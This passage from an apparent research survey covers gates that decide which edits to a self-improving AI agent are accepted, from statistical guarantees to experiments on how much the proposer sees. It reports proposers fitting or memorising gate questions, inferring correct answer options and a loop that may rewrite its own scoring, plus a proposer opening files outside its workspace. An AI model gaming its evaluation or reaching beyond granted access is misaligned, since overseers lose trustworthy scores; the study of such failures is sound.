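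For the two larger models, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that deleting it would give a large, known gain. Over five seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), 42% of greedy acceptance's commits were false with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE kept only the real repair. Both rules raised accuracy by 57 points with the 1.5-billion model. With the 3-billion model, PACE raised it by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied so much between seeds that the difference may be noise. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

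In other runs, no large gain was available and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. Over three seeds, greedy acceptance committed 13 to 21 edits per run, of which the audit labelled 72% to 100% false. PACE committed fewer than one per run. Under the greedy rule, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the smallest model but did not fall with the largest, even though all the largest model's commits were labelled false. Some of those commits may have been gains too small to detect with 120 questions.

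These results are good evidence against greedy acceptance on 40 questions, but weaker evidence for betting in particular, because a conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in the main comparisons. Hu and Tang also saw accuracy fall under greedy acceptance in exploratory runs, but the loss did not recur when they repeated the test with a plan fixed in advance.

### Where the PACE guarantee stops

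The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If a proposer submits 200 useless edits, the guarantee permits an average of ten false commits. Shawn states this and reports rejecting a correction for repeated testing because it sometimes missed the planted repair.

PACE can also miss part of a real gain. When Shawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of its commits were false. PACE recovered 14 points and made no false commits.

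The most serious problem is the assumption that a useless candidate wins at most half the untied questions. This is reasonable if the gate's questions did not influence the candidate. But suppose the shop's proposer had seen them and wrote an answer key for eight questions the agent was failing. The edit would win all eight, the stake would reach 25.6, and PACE would accept an edit that helps no other customer. Hiding the questions prevents this kind of copying, but decisions from earlier rounds still leak information. Shawn treats this leakage as something to measure and does not claim that the theorem covers it.

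Choosing among candidates causes a similar failure. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds, for PACE or for conventional paired tests, if the edit being tested was picked as the best scorer of several or if questions are reused across rounds.

Reuse can also make edits harder to accept, because the next candidate has to beat the current version's inflated score. Hu and Tang suggest that this may make greedy acceptance more cautious than theory for fresh data predicts. It might help explain why stricter rules did not improve final accuracy in their planned study. With 16 gate questions, a rule using a margin of the kind described above finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. Choosing an edit on half the questions and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below, though both differences could be noise. A conventional paired test at the 5% level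 lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on a question-sorting task, where early rewrites offered large gains that the test was too strict to accept.

A developer who cares only about the final score may do well enough with a greedy rule, at least while large gains are available. A stricter gate is easier to justify when each accepted change goes live, or when someone will later rely on the record of which changes worked.

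### Guarantees for a whole run

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the guarantee from one decision to the whole run. In their method, REUSE, the proposer learns only which candidate won, if any. The gate data can therefore influence later candidates only through the sequence of past decisions, and the gate can share out its error allowance over every sequence that might have occurred. With K candidates per round, the number of possible histories before round t that contain p acceptances is

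C(t − 1, p) × K^p

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds in which an acceptance happened. If the total allowance is 5%, then with probability at least 95% every accepted change in the run is a real improvement.

The standard of proof rises steeply over successive rounds. Suppose there is one candidate per round and, as in one of Sun and colleagues' analyses, half of each allowance goes to the acceptance test. By their formula, a candidate with no losses needs eight wins in the first round. In round 100, after five acceptances, such a candidate needs 51 wins, which is more than the shop's thirty gate questions can provide.

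Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a task with plenty of data, in which a language model adjusted a conventional program for classifying forest cover. Over thirty runs with 2,000 gate examples, greedy choice of the best candidate made 75 false commits out of about 390. A paired test modelled on PACE made 4, and REUSE made none. Final accuracy rose by 7.04 points with the greedy rule, 6.45 with the paired test and 7.02 with REUSE. The greedy rule's false commits therefore did not visibly reduce final accuracy, but REUSE reached nearly the same accuracy with about three accepted changes per run instead of thirteen.

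Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, give a related bound on the error of every score the gate measures:

error ≤ √[ (k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / 2n ]

Here n is the number of questions per task category, T the number of rounds, k the maximum number of acceptances before the gate replaces its questions, K the number of categories, m the number of versions scored per round, and δ the chance that the bound fails. With one category, two versions per round, 100 rounds, at most ten acceptances and a 5% chance of failure, keeping every error within five points takes about 11,000 questions. If every candidate had existed before the gate drew its questions, the k ln(T + 1) term would vanish and about 1,800 would be enough. The extra questions are needed because the proposer can learn from the gate's decisions.

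Hamm and Zhang call these worst-case bounds loose. In their simulations, average accuracy fell noticeably in at most 5% of runs when they required a gain of two standard errors, which takes far less data than the proven margin. This seems a sensible compromise for most developers, though it has no guarantee.

A rule based on the average can also miss a regression in one task category. Many gates check for this by comparing each candidate's category scores with those of the current version and allowing a small loss. With a tolerance of two points, ten accepted edits could lower one category's score by twenty points. Hamm and Zhang prove that if the gate instead compares each category with its starting score, the total loss is at most one tolerance plus twice the measurement error, however many edits the gate accepts. The same fix would suit Sports Agent's rule for cleaning up old instructions.

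They also tested this with Qwen3-4B on six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. In 13 of 30 runs under two rules that used only the average, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score at some point. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered geometry accuracy from 29% to 8%. None of these losses remained at the end, so a final test would have missed them. Two other rules, which compared each category with its starting score or its best score so far, prevented such losses in all 30 of their runs. The starting-score rule gained 37 points on average, compared with 44 for greedy acceptance.

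### Conditions for trusting a chosen successor

Lu sets out sufficient conditions for believing that a chosen successor will do better in use, and not just on the test. Before each test, the developer fixes the candidate, the current version, the measure of success and the number of questions m. The gate then runs both versions on m fresh questions, independent of one another given everything that has happened so far. Finally, the developer sets an allowance b for the difference between the test and real use, and justifies it with outside evidence. With τ as the smallest gain worth having and δ as the error allowance for the decision, the gate accepts only if

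average measured gain > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

Every test uses part of the run's error budget, including tests of candidates that the gate rejects. The sum of the δ values is an upper bound on the probability of at least one false acceptance.

These conditions are hard to meet even in the easiest case. If τ and b are zero and δ is 5%, a test on forty questions must show a net gain of sixteen. Accepting a measured gain of five points requires about 2,400 fresh questions.

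No amount of testing can give the value of b. If the shop's gate tests only questions about last spring's orders and customers now mostly want refunds, adding more questions about those orders will make the developer more confident about performance on the wrong questions. In Lu's extreme example, a test always shows a gain while performance in use falls, and the only protection is an allowance so large that the gate never accepts.

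Repeated votes from AI judges can't always replace fresh questions. Lu proves that majority voting reduces error if the votes on a given answer are independent and if, for every answer and not just on average, each vote has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If a judge wrongly approves a certain answer 25% of the time, a majority of three independent votes approves it 16% of the time. If all three votes share the same cause of error, the figure stays at 25%. Independence doesn't help when the judge is usually wrong about a particular answer. If it approves a bad edit 90% of the time, a majority of three independent votes approves it 97% of the time. The correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that judges that share a model or training data probably fail both conditions on some answers.

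### Limits on what an agent can learn

Another way to make reused data safe, besides counting decisions, is to limit what the agent can become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider the family of predictors that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They measure the family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. They prove that enough data can guarantee near-best performance, whatever the distribution of tasks, if and only if this dimension is finite. If the prompt can grow without limit, it can store an answer for every question the developer ever collects, like the shop's answer key, and a perfect score on those questions doesn't guarantee that the agent will answer the next customer correctly.

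Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule for accepting edits. An edit must reduce error on the gate data by more than a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of limited flexibility that the developer chose before seeing those data. The same gate data can then be reused for any number of rounds, because the error bound covers every member of the family at once, however the proposer searches.

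But useful families are huge. A prompt addition of 125 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^1000 possible forms. A simple bound that covers all of them to within five points needs about 140,000 questions, far more than the 11,000 in the earlier example that counted decisions. Capping prompt length is still worthwhile as a crude defence against memorized answers, but it is unlikely to be enough to certify a gate of ordinary size.

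The guarantee also fails if the agent can weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gate stay fixed, or that any change to it preserve the same limit on flexibility. Seong and colleagues propose an outer loop that can rewrite the scoring function, and it has no such protection.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models agents as programs whose behaviour has no fixed bound and whose proposals can refer to themselves. It proves that in this most general setting, even a protected gate that always reaches a decision cannot both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement, and that hiding the gate from the proposer does not change this. Time limits and a finite number of candidates make a correct gate possible again, but it is correct only with respect to the score it measures.

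## Experiments on what the proposer is allowed to see

The guarantees for a whole run assume that the proposer learns about the gate's questions only through past decisions. Many developers show it much more, because a proposer that can read the failed runs seems better able to repair them. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how that access affects the scores.

The agents answer questions about videos. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, views the frames and answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the proposer and rewrites the harness. The harness controls, among other things, which frames the small model sees and whether it checks its answer. In the basic version of the loop, VHarness-BRSI, the proposer writes three new harnesses per round after reading the code and scores of the earlier ones. The gate scores each new harness once, always on the same questions. At the end of the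 run, the loop deploys the harness with the highest gate score.

### Three levels of access

Lin and colleagues kept this loop fixed and changed only how much the proposer could see about the gate questions. In the Blindfolded arm, the proposer saw which option the agent chose for each question, whether it was correct, and about ten counters, such as the number of frames and tool calls. In the Trace arm, it could also read the questions, the answer options and full records of the runs. In the Multimodal arm, it could view the video frames as well, which is the normal level of access in VHarness-BRSI. The gate questions therefore also served as diagnosis data in the Trace and Multimodal arms.

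All 27 runs used LongVideoBench, which has 1,337 usable questions, typically about specific moments in long videos. The gate used 33%, 50% or 75% of the questions, and the rest became final test data. Each arm had three seeds at each gate size, and each run was limited to 90 candidate harnesses.

On average, harnesses scored higher at the gate than on the final test by 2.0 points in the Blindfolded arm, 2.9 in the Trace arm and 3.2 in the Multimodal arm. Simple harnesses that people wrote without seeing the questions showed no such gap. With only nine runs per arm, the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% intervals are about 1.1 to 3.0 points for Blindfolded and 2.2 to 4.2 for Multimodal.

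The fitting was subtler than the invented shop's answer key. Before scoring a candidate, an automatic check rejected any code that contained large lookup tables or tried to identify particular questions. But proposers that could read the questions still quoted them in their code, at 1.55 times the rate expected by chance in the Trace arm and 1.27 times in the Multimodal arm. Blindfolded proposers quoted them no more often than expected by chance. Nearly all the quotations were in comments explaining a design choice. One mentioned "a white bowl containing potatoes". The proposer had designed part of the harness with that question in mind, although the harness did not contain the answer.

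### What a gate verdict contains

Lin and colleagues define a verdict as the candidate's gate score minus the score of the champion, which is the best-scoring version so far. Each gate score is the sum of the accuracy the harness would reach on new questions, any fit that helps only on the gate's questions, and luck. Subtracting one score from the other gives

verdict = Δ + S − ω + ε

Here Δ is the true gain, S is how much more closely the candidate fits the gate questions than the champion does, and ε is noise that averages zero. The remaining term, ω, is champion inflation, the average amount by which luck has raised the champion's score. It is positive because the loop chose the champion for scoring highest. If the scores of twenty equally good versions vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

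Suppose the shop's gate has 200 questions and the proposer has read them. The proposer writes a new answer-key edit for some of those questions, and the gate compares each of the two edits, this one and the paging edit, with the same champion. The figures are invented.

| Edit | True gain (Δ) | Fit (S) | Champion inflation (−ω) | Noise (ε) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paging edit | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
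| New answer-key edit | 0 | +2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

A greedy gate rejects the real repair and accepts the answer key.

The noise depends on how many answers an edit changes. If d answers flip between right and wrong on a gate of n questions, the standard deviation of the measured score change is about 100√d / n points. With 450 questions and 25 flips, that is 1.1 points. In runs on another benchmark, Video-MME, the improvements the loop accepted early in the search averaged only 0.5 to 0.9 points, so most acceptances were well within the noise.

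Lin and colleagues estimated champion inflation from pairs of candidates and champions that were both scored on the final test. They subtracted the average gain at the gate from the average gain on the final test, which gave about 1.0 point on Video-MME and 0.4 on LongVideoBench. This is a net figure, because a champion that fitted the gate questions more closely than its challengers would produce the same pattern.

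As Hu and Tang suggested, a champion with an inflated score makes it harder for new candidates to pass the gate. On Video-MME, some candidates that failed to beat the champion at the gate were also scored on the final test, and 37% of them beat the champion there. The proposer built on only 8% of the candidates that failed to beat the champion at the gate, compared with 77% of those that did.

In two runs with the same settings, the proposer tried showing the small model more frames. In one run, the model answered ten more questions correctly, and the run went on to use more frames. In the other, it answered ten fewer correctly, and the proposer wrote in its memory file that the frame count was "MINED OUT". That run's champion never used more than 16 frames. Over twelve runs, final harnesses that used more frames averaged 67.6% on the final test, against 64.9% for those that stayed near 16.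 More information about past verdicts can therefore also mislead a proposer if it treats a noisy result as settled.

### How much of a higher score is real

To measure fit, Lin and colleagues compared the harnesses within each run of the LongVideoBench experiment and asked why some scored higher at the gate than others. Champion inflation does not affect this comparison because it shifts the verdicts on all candidates facing the same champion by the same amount. The differences therefore have three other possible sources.

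They calculated the share due to real gain as

real-gain share = covariance of gate and final test scores / variance of gate scores

The share is the slope of a line through a plot of final test scores against gate scores. A share of 54% means a harness that scores one point higher at the gate scores, on average, 0.54 points higher on the final test.

To estimate the noise share, they repeatedly split the gate questions into random halves and compared each harness's scores on the two halves. True accuracy and fit should raise both scores about equally, so differences between them are noise. Each half-score has twice the noise variance of the full score, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again, so dividing the variance of the difference by four gives the noise variance of the full score. The fit share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

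| Arm | Real gain | Fit to gate questions | Noise | Deployed harness: gate score | Deployed harness: final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded | 54% | 31% | 16% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Trace | 35% | 51% | 14% | 71.0% | 66.3% |
| Multimodal | 30% | 56% | 14% | 71.1% | 65.7% |

The extra access left the noise share almost unchanged but moved about a quarter of the total from real gain to fit, even though the Multimodal proposers also had written guidance against overfitting. The difference between the Blindfolded and Multimodal arms is fairly secure, since the Blindfolded real-gain share was higher in 98% of resamples. However, the order of neighbouring arms can reverse when one of the gate sizes is left out.

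Because fit is the remainder, an error in either of the other estimates also changes the fit share. The quotations in the code and a prediction test both support the interpretation. Lin and colleagues used the real-gain shares to predict the final test scores of the deployed harnesses, with an average error of 0.34 points. Assuming that every gate gain was real would have overestimated those scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

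The deployed harnesses differed much less in quality than in fit. Their final test scores fell by 0.8 points from the Blindfolded arm to the Multimodal arm, and the intervals overlap. Letting the proposer read the questions mainly made the gate score less trustworthy.

Hiding the text did not eliminate fit either. A Blindfolded proposer still learns which answers were right and can infer more from past decisions. In a later run with the same kind of feedback, a proposer worked out the correct options for 402 of 450 gate questions. It could not use them directly, because the code check stopped the harness from recognizing individual questions.

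### The redesigned system

VHarness-SRSI, the redesigned system, gives the proposer only the Blindfolded feedback and also changes how the search works. A deny list stops the proposer's file, search and shell tools from reaching the questions. Lin and colleagues added the list because the proposer had opened files outside its workspace in two runs of another of their experiments, and they had excluded those runs as a result.

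The search begins with warm-up rounds. Each has three free proposals, one candidate that removes a mechanism from the harness, and one that roughly doubles or halves a mechanism's use. The last two are controlled experiments that the system runs regardless of earlier verdicts. After the warm-up, the proposer develops up to seven mechanisms in separate branches, all starting from the same harness. The system selects up to three branches, tests every combination of their changes and refines the results.

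| Benchmark | Final test score, VHarness-BRSI | Final test score, VHarness-SRSI | Gap between gate and final test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 66.5 | 70.1 | 5.7 → 4.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 66.6 | 67.3 | 3.6 → 3.8 |
| OVO-Bench | 67.2 | 72.5 | 5.7 → 1.3 |
| MomentSeeker | 19.0 | 23.0 | 4.8 → 2.3 |
| Mean | 54.8 | 58.2 | 4.95 → 3.08 |

The mean final test score rose by 3.4 points, a relative gain of 6.2%, and the mean gap fell by 37.9%. Some of the gain came from using more resources on each question. On Video-MME, the new harnesses showed the small model an average of 106 frames per question, up from 55. When Lin and colleagues considered only harnesses within the old frame budget, 1.7 of the 3.4 points remained.

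They tested hiding the questions by itself on only one benchmark, LongVideoBench. With a third of the questions at the gate, the Multimodal arm averaged 65.4% on the final test, the Blindfolded arm 66.9% and the full redesign 67.3%. By that comparison, hiding the questions accounts for 1.5 points of the 1.9-point improvement, or about 80%. The gain also held on questions about videos that did not appear in the gate data.

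That 80% does not apply to the headline result. The redesign helped least on LongVideoBench, and the comparison used a weaker baseline. The Multimodal runs had 30 rounds and no perception tools, whereas the VHarness-BRSI runs in the table had 50 rounds and scored 66.6%. The Blindfolded arm, which hid the questions, beat that score by only 0.3 points, though it also had a shorter search. Across all three gate sizes, it led the Multimodal arm by 0.8 points.

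On Video-MME, most of the gain seems to come from the warm-up. A version of VHarness-SRSI that still hid the questions but used only free proposals in the warm-up reached 67.3%, compared with 66.5% for VHarness-BRSI and 70.1% for the full redesign. If the effects simply add up, hiding the questions and developing mechanisms in branches together contributed 0.8 points, and the controlled experiments in the warm-up contributed 2.8. These figures are rough because each version had only three runs. The gap fell most on OVO-Bench, where Lin and colleagues did not test the components separately. Hiding the questions probably adds about one point to the final test score.

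### When the proposer sees too little

In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) withheld considerably more. Their optimizer is a single agent that runs a prompt on a set of training questions, studies up to fifteen of the worst failures and writes a new prompt. It normally has analysis tools for reading individual questions, scores and run records. In the score-only version, it learns only the overall score after each round.

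With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimizer, the final test score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, was 68.5% with the analysis tools and 39.3% without them. At first the optimizer could not complete the score-only version because its instructions still referred to the missing tools and it kept calling them. The 39.3% comes from a rerun with those references removed. In that rerun, the optimizer found no improvement and kept the original prompt, so 39.3% is also the original prompt's score.

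An intermediate version gave the optimizer a score for every question and the evaluator's comments on failures, but not the questions or the run records. It reached 36.1%, slightly below the original prompt. The procedure returns whichever prompt did best on the training questions, so the returned prompt presumably improved the training score without helping on new questions. Partial feedback may have given the optimizer enough information to fit the training set but not to diagnose the failures.

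A stronger optimizer produced much better results on some tasks. The next table shows results with GPT-5 as the optimizer and GPT-4.1 Mini still doing the tasks. HotpotQA is a public benchmark, and the others are business tasks from the software company UiPath.

| Task | Original prompt | Optimized with overall scores only | Optimized with all analysis tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
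| Database queries | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Insurance claim history | 66.6% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Customer support routing | 79.8% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Meeting scheduling | 51.4% | 36.1% | 71.1% |

Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 can already write good instructions for familiar tasks and needs the failure records only for unusual ones. This explanation fits the small loss on HotpotQA and the 35-point loss on meeting scheduling. However, they proposed it after seeing the public-benchmark results and tested it on only five business tasks. The figures also seem to come from repeated evaluations of a single optimized prompt for each setting. If so, luck in the prompt search could explain part of any difference.

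More detail does not always produce better prompts. Another test with GPT-5 removed most of the guidance on analysing errors and gave the optimizer five failures to study instead of fifteen. On HotpotQA and a fact-checking benchmark, the resulting prompts did worse than those from the score-only version. With so few cases and little guidance, the optimizer tended to write patches for those specific cases.

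The optimizer can also lack facts about the system. In the insurance task, a run had to end with a particular tool call, but the optimizer saw only the required output fields. In several runs, it told the agent to return its answer as plain structured text. The content was correct, but the agent sometimes never submitted it and kept running until it reached the step limit.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar result for Meta-Harness, the system that VHarness-BRSI extends. Its search stalled near the starting score when the optimizer received only scores or short summaries, but did better when the optimizer could search the raw run records. The LongVideoBench results, in which hiding the questions did no visible harm, may not contradict this, because the Blindfolded proposer still had the earlier code and per-question counters. It could see, for example, that a harness used more frames on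 the questions it got wrong. It was also a very capable model working on a public benchmark, the conditions in which GPT-5 needed the analysis tools least. Under VHarness-SRSI, the less capable proposers Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also produced harnesses that beat the hand-written ones, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether those models would have done better with the questions in view.

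### Familiar tasks and changed conditions

The benefit of detailed feedback may not show up on tasks similar to those used for diagnosis. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) improved the harness of a simulated robot that selects and handles objects. For each decision, a diagnosing model checks whether feedback from the robot's previous action reached the controlling model and whether the next action made sensible use of it. If the feedback was missing, the code that assembles the controlling model's input probably needs repair; if it was present but ignored, the written instructions probably do. The proposer sees summaries of these diagnoses but never the raw records.

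In the outcome-only version, the proposer saw the task descriptions and was told whether each attempt succeeded. The final test included familiar tasks and tasks with shifted conditions. The shifted tasks required common sense to identify the target, had longer and less direct instructions, or used unfamiliar textures.

| Version | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 58.3% | 43.5% |
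| Outcomes only | 62.1% | 41.6% |
| With diagnosis | 63.8% | 55.7% |

On familiar tasks, the two kinds of feedback gave nearly the same result. On shifted tasks, diagnosis gained 12.2 points over the initial harness, while outcome-only feedback lost 1.9. The loss is about 13 successes out of 680 and could be chance. The 14-point difference between the two versions is much too large to be noise in the final test, but each version had only one search, so how much the result would vary between searches is largely unknown.

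However, diagnosis did not always lead to a useful edit. When Feng and colleagues kept the diagnoses but removed the instructions on how to organize changes, the resulting harness did about two points worse than the initial one on both kinds of task.

### Giving the proposer and the gate different questions

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the harm in the LongVideoBench experiment came from reading the questions that the gate would use, while the benefit in the other experiments came from reading failures. A developer could keep the benefit and avoid the harm by separating diagnosis data from gate data, as Self-Harness does. A proposer could still design a harness around a detail in the diagnosis data, such as a white bowl of potatoes, but doing so would no longer help it pass the gate.

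None of the three experiments tests this division directly. Lin and colleagues used the same questions for feedback and acceptance in every arm, so they compared a proposer that saw the gate questions with one that did not. Dumitrescu and colleagues also used the same training data for diagnosis and selection. Feng and colleagues used 30 tasks for diagnosis and a separate 30 for the gate in every version, so their results cannot show what the split contributed. A direct test would keep the total number of tasks fixed and compare a proposer that reads all of them with one that reads half while the gate uses the other half.

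Dumitrescu and colleagues argue that with few labelled examples, a separate gate set may be too small for reliable selection and leaves less material for diagnosis. By the noise formula, halving a gate of 450 questions raises the standard deviation of the verdict from 1.1 points to about 1.6, if an edit flips the same proportion of answers. With 30 gate tasks, one success adds 3.3 points to the score. Using separate data also does not reduce champion inflation.

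In the robot experiment, the gate's tasks were separate from the diagnosis tasks but came from the same familiar conditions, so the mismatch between test and use that Lu's allowance b covers remained. The outcome-only harness passed the gate but did no better than the initial harness on the shifted tasks. To catch that failure, the gate would need some tasks from the conditions in which people will use the agent.

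## Studies of whether diagnosis steers the change

Diagnosis helped the simulated robot on shifted tasks, but the better final score doesn't show why. The proposer may have repaired the faults identified in the diagnosis, or it may have written fairly random edits and the gate kept the ones that happened to work. To tell these apart, a researcher has to examine individual edits and measure whether they repair the failures that prompted them more often than other failures, and how much they break.

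The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, is suited to testing whether diagnosis steers the change. It separates diagnosis from modification more sharply than most systems do, it often selects at random which failure to diagnose, and its logs are public.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine divides the work

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the system around an archive of agents. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. It then draws one of the tasks the parent failed. In some iterations it instead uses a general goal the designers wrote, such as "solve empty patches" for agents that often finish without changing any code.

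OpenAI's reasoning model o1 diagnoses the failure by reading the log of the failed run, including the hidden test results, and then proposes an improvement to the agent. It is instructed to make the improvement general rather than a fix for that one task. A coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then implements the proposal without seeing the failure. In the main version of the system, this coding agent is the parent itself.

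The editor works in a separate context from the diagnoser, with less information and a different model. Each child agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then more if it does well, and its score determines whether it joins the archive and how often it becomes a parent. The failures used for diagnosis come from the same benchmark, so acceptance isn't tested on separate data. On SWE-bench Verified, the first agent solved 20% of its tasks and the best descendant solved 50%.

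### A randomization test on the logs

Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses the random draw as a natural experiment. Suppose a parent failed twenty tasks and its child passes three of them. If the failure that o1 read had no influence on the edit, it has the same 15% chance as any other of being among the three. Adding up these chances over every edit gives the number of edits that would be expected to fix the failure o1 read if diagnosis had no influence. The idea goes back to Luria and Delbrück, who asked in 1943 whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

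The logs contain 145 edits for which the test is possible. Of these, 12 repaired their target, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The children repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference is −8.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

The main test is a bet like the one in PACE, except that the stake grows when an edit repairs its target. The stake needed to reach the same threshold of 20, but it finished at 0.15. The test could still have missed a small effect. With this many edits, it would have detected a ten-point increase in the target's repair rate due to diagnosis 96% of the time, but a six-point increase only 72% of the time.

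o1's proposals may have suited the kind of task rather than the specific task. Rong He checked this by comparing the parent's other failures in the same programming language, or the same software project, with failures elsewhere. Neither comparison showed a detectable advantage.

This may be because some of o1's proposals were not specific to the failure it had read. Early in one run, o1 responded to three different failures in two software projects by suggesting the same change, which was to let the agent's editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That may well be a good idea, but o1 could have suggested it after reading almost any failure. If an edit helps with every failure equally, the test won't show that it favors the one o1 read, however useful the edit is. The result therefore shows no detectable link between the failure o1 read and the failures the edit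 repaired, but the diagnoses could still be correct and the edits useful.

The designers' own goals did not clearly do better. On average, edits with a goal from the designers changed the score by 0.34 points, and edits that began from o1's diagnosis changed it by 0.33. One of the designers' goals was to stay within the context limit. Across all attempts, the chance of producing a working child that hit the limit less often than its parent was three percentage points higher with this goal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every working child given the goal did hit the limit less often than its parent, but only 18% of attempts with the goal produced a working child with enough test results to compare, against 40% of other attempts.

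### How selection alone could produce the rise

If the edits were not detectably targeted, something else must explain the rise from 20% to 50%. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change per edit was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effects average zero. The simulated edits had the same spread as the real ones, after subtracting estimated measurement noise, and the same chance of producing a working agent. The simulation also followed the real system's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. It covered three versions of the system: the main one, one in which the original agent edits every descendant, and one without an archive, in which each working child replaces its parent whatever its score.

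| Version | Best score observed | Median best score in 2,000 simulations | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits itself, with archive | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent edits every descendant | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive, no selection by score | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

This works because many edits help even when the average effect is zero. The archive uses those as the basis for later edits and mostly drops the rest. A simulated edit worth six points is a real improvement, not a false commit, but nobody had to understand a failure to find it.

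The match is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because the simulation's spread and noise were taken from the same runs it then reproduced. It shows that undirected edits plus selection would be enough to explain the rise, but not whether that is what happened. The run without an archive is more informative because nothing in it selected edits by score. Its best agent improved only from 20% to 23.3% in 80 iterations, and it should have improved more if the average edit had raised the score by much more than half a point.

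The same logs also provide evidence on who should write the edits. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the rates were 75% for self-editing and 23% for the original agent. There was no sign that better agents wrote more valuable edits. The original agent seems to have had increasing trouble changing programs that no longer resembled it. This is a drawback of separation, but a developer could probably reduce it by upgrading the editor from time to time.

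### Repairing one answer and breaking others

The logs can't show what would have happened if the editor had seen the failure, so Rong He ran a controlled study in which it did. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, while following a short written playbook. The same model then acted as editor. Given the playbook, one randomly chosen failure and the correct answer, it wrote a brief diagnosis and then a complete new playbook in a single reply, so diagnosis and modification were not separated.

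One starting playbook was clean, with three sensible lines about thinking briefly and how to present the answer. The other added three bad rules. The model followed two of them: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and write counts in words.

| | Clean playbook | Playbook with planted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Chance that the edit repaired the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
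| Chance that it repaired another failure | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Edits that raised the score | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

A diagnosis can steer an edit, but the edit can still be bad. With the clean playbook, the editor corrected about ten wrong answers on average and broke about 44 right ones.

Broad edits tend to hurt an agent that already answers most questions correctly. The clean playbook got 143 questions right and 37 wrong, so an edit that repairs one failure but breaks just 1% of the right answers is a net loss. The edits tested broke 31% of the right answers on average, which would be a net loss even if an edit repaired all 37 failures. Edits had more to gain when the playbook contained planted rules, because each rule caused many failures that a single repair could fix. With those rules in place, edits repaired other failures in the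 same category as the one shown 21 percentage points more often than failures in other categories. The clean playbook showed no detectable difference of this kind.

Much of the damage came from changes to one line of the playbook, which told the model to keep its reasoning under 150 words and finish with "Answer:". Editors with a planted rule to fix mostly left that line alone, while editors of the clean playbook had nothing obvious to remove and usually rewrote everything. Clean playbooks lost 4.9 points when editors kept the line and 26.0 when they changed it. When Rong He accepted other answer formats and let cut-off answers run on, the average loss fell from 19 points to 9.8, so about half of it came from the scoring rules. That half would still matter in a real pipeline where another program reads the answer line.

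Editors who saw no concrete failure did even worse. Six who were told only which category was weak lost an average of 38.4 points with the clean playbook, and three who received no evidence lost 35.4. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that a concrete failure at least gives the editor something to do other than rewrite the whole text.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

The two planted rules that the model obeyed got very different diagnoses. In five of six rounding failures, the editor wrote that the agent had rounded when the question didn't call for it, and narrowed the rule accordingly. All five edits repaired the failure and stopped the rule from doing harm.

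The playbook's number-words rule required agents to write numbers as words, so an agent that had counted correctly wrote "five" when the scoring expected "5". In seven of twelve such cases the diagnosis mentioned the rule, but in six of those the editor wrongly blamed the agent for not following it. None of the twelve edits removed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly.

The editor was told to keep the format rules for the final answer, which might have protected the number-words rule. When Rong He relaxed that restriction in a small check, one edit in eleven fixed the problem, compared with none before. The classification of the diagnoses is exploratory and relies on a single coder, whom the paper identifies as an AI assistant in one place and as its human author in another.

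These were the kind of plausible but false explanations that worried the designers of separated pipelines. The editor had the playbook, the agent's response and the right answer, but nothing stopped it from writing an explanation that the response plainly contradicted. A gate could reject the resulting edit but would not correct the explanation, so the next round could start from the same mistake.

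### Changing only the failure shown

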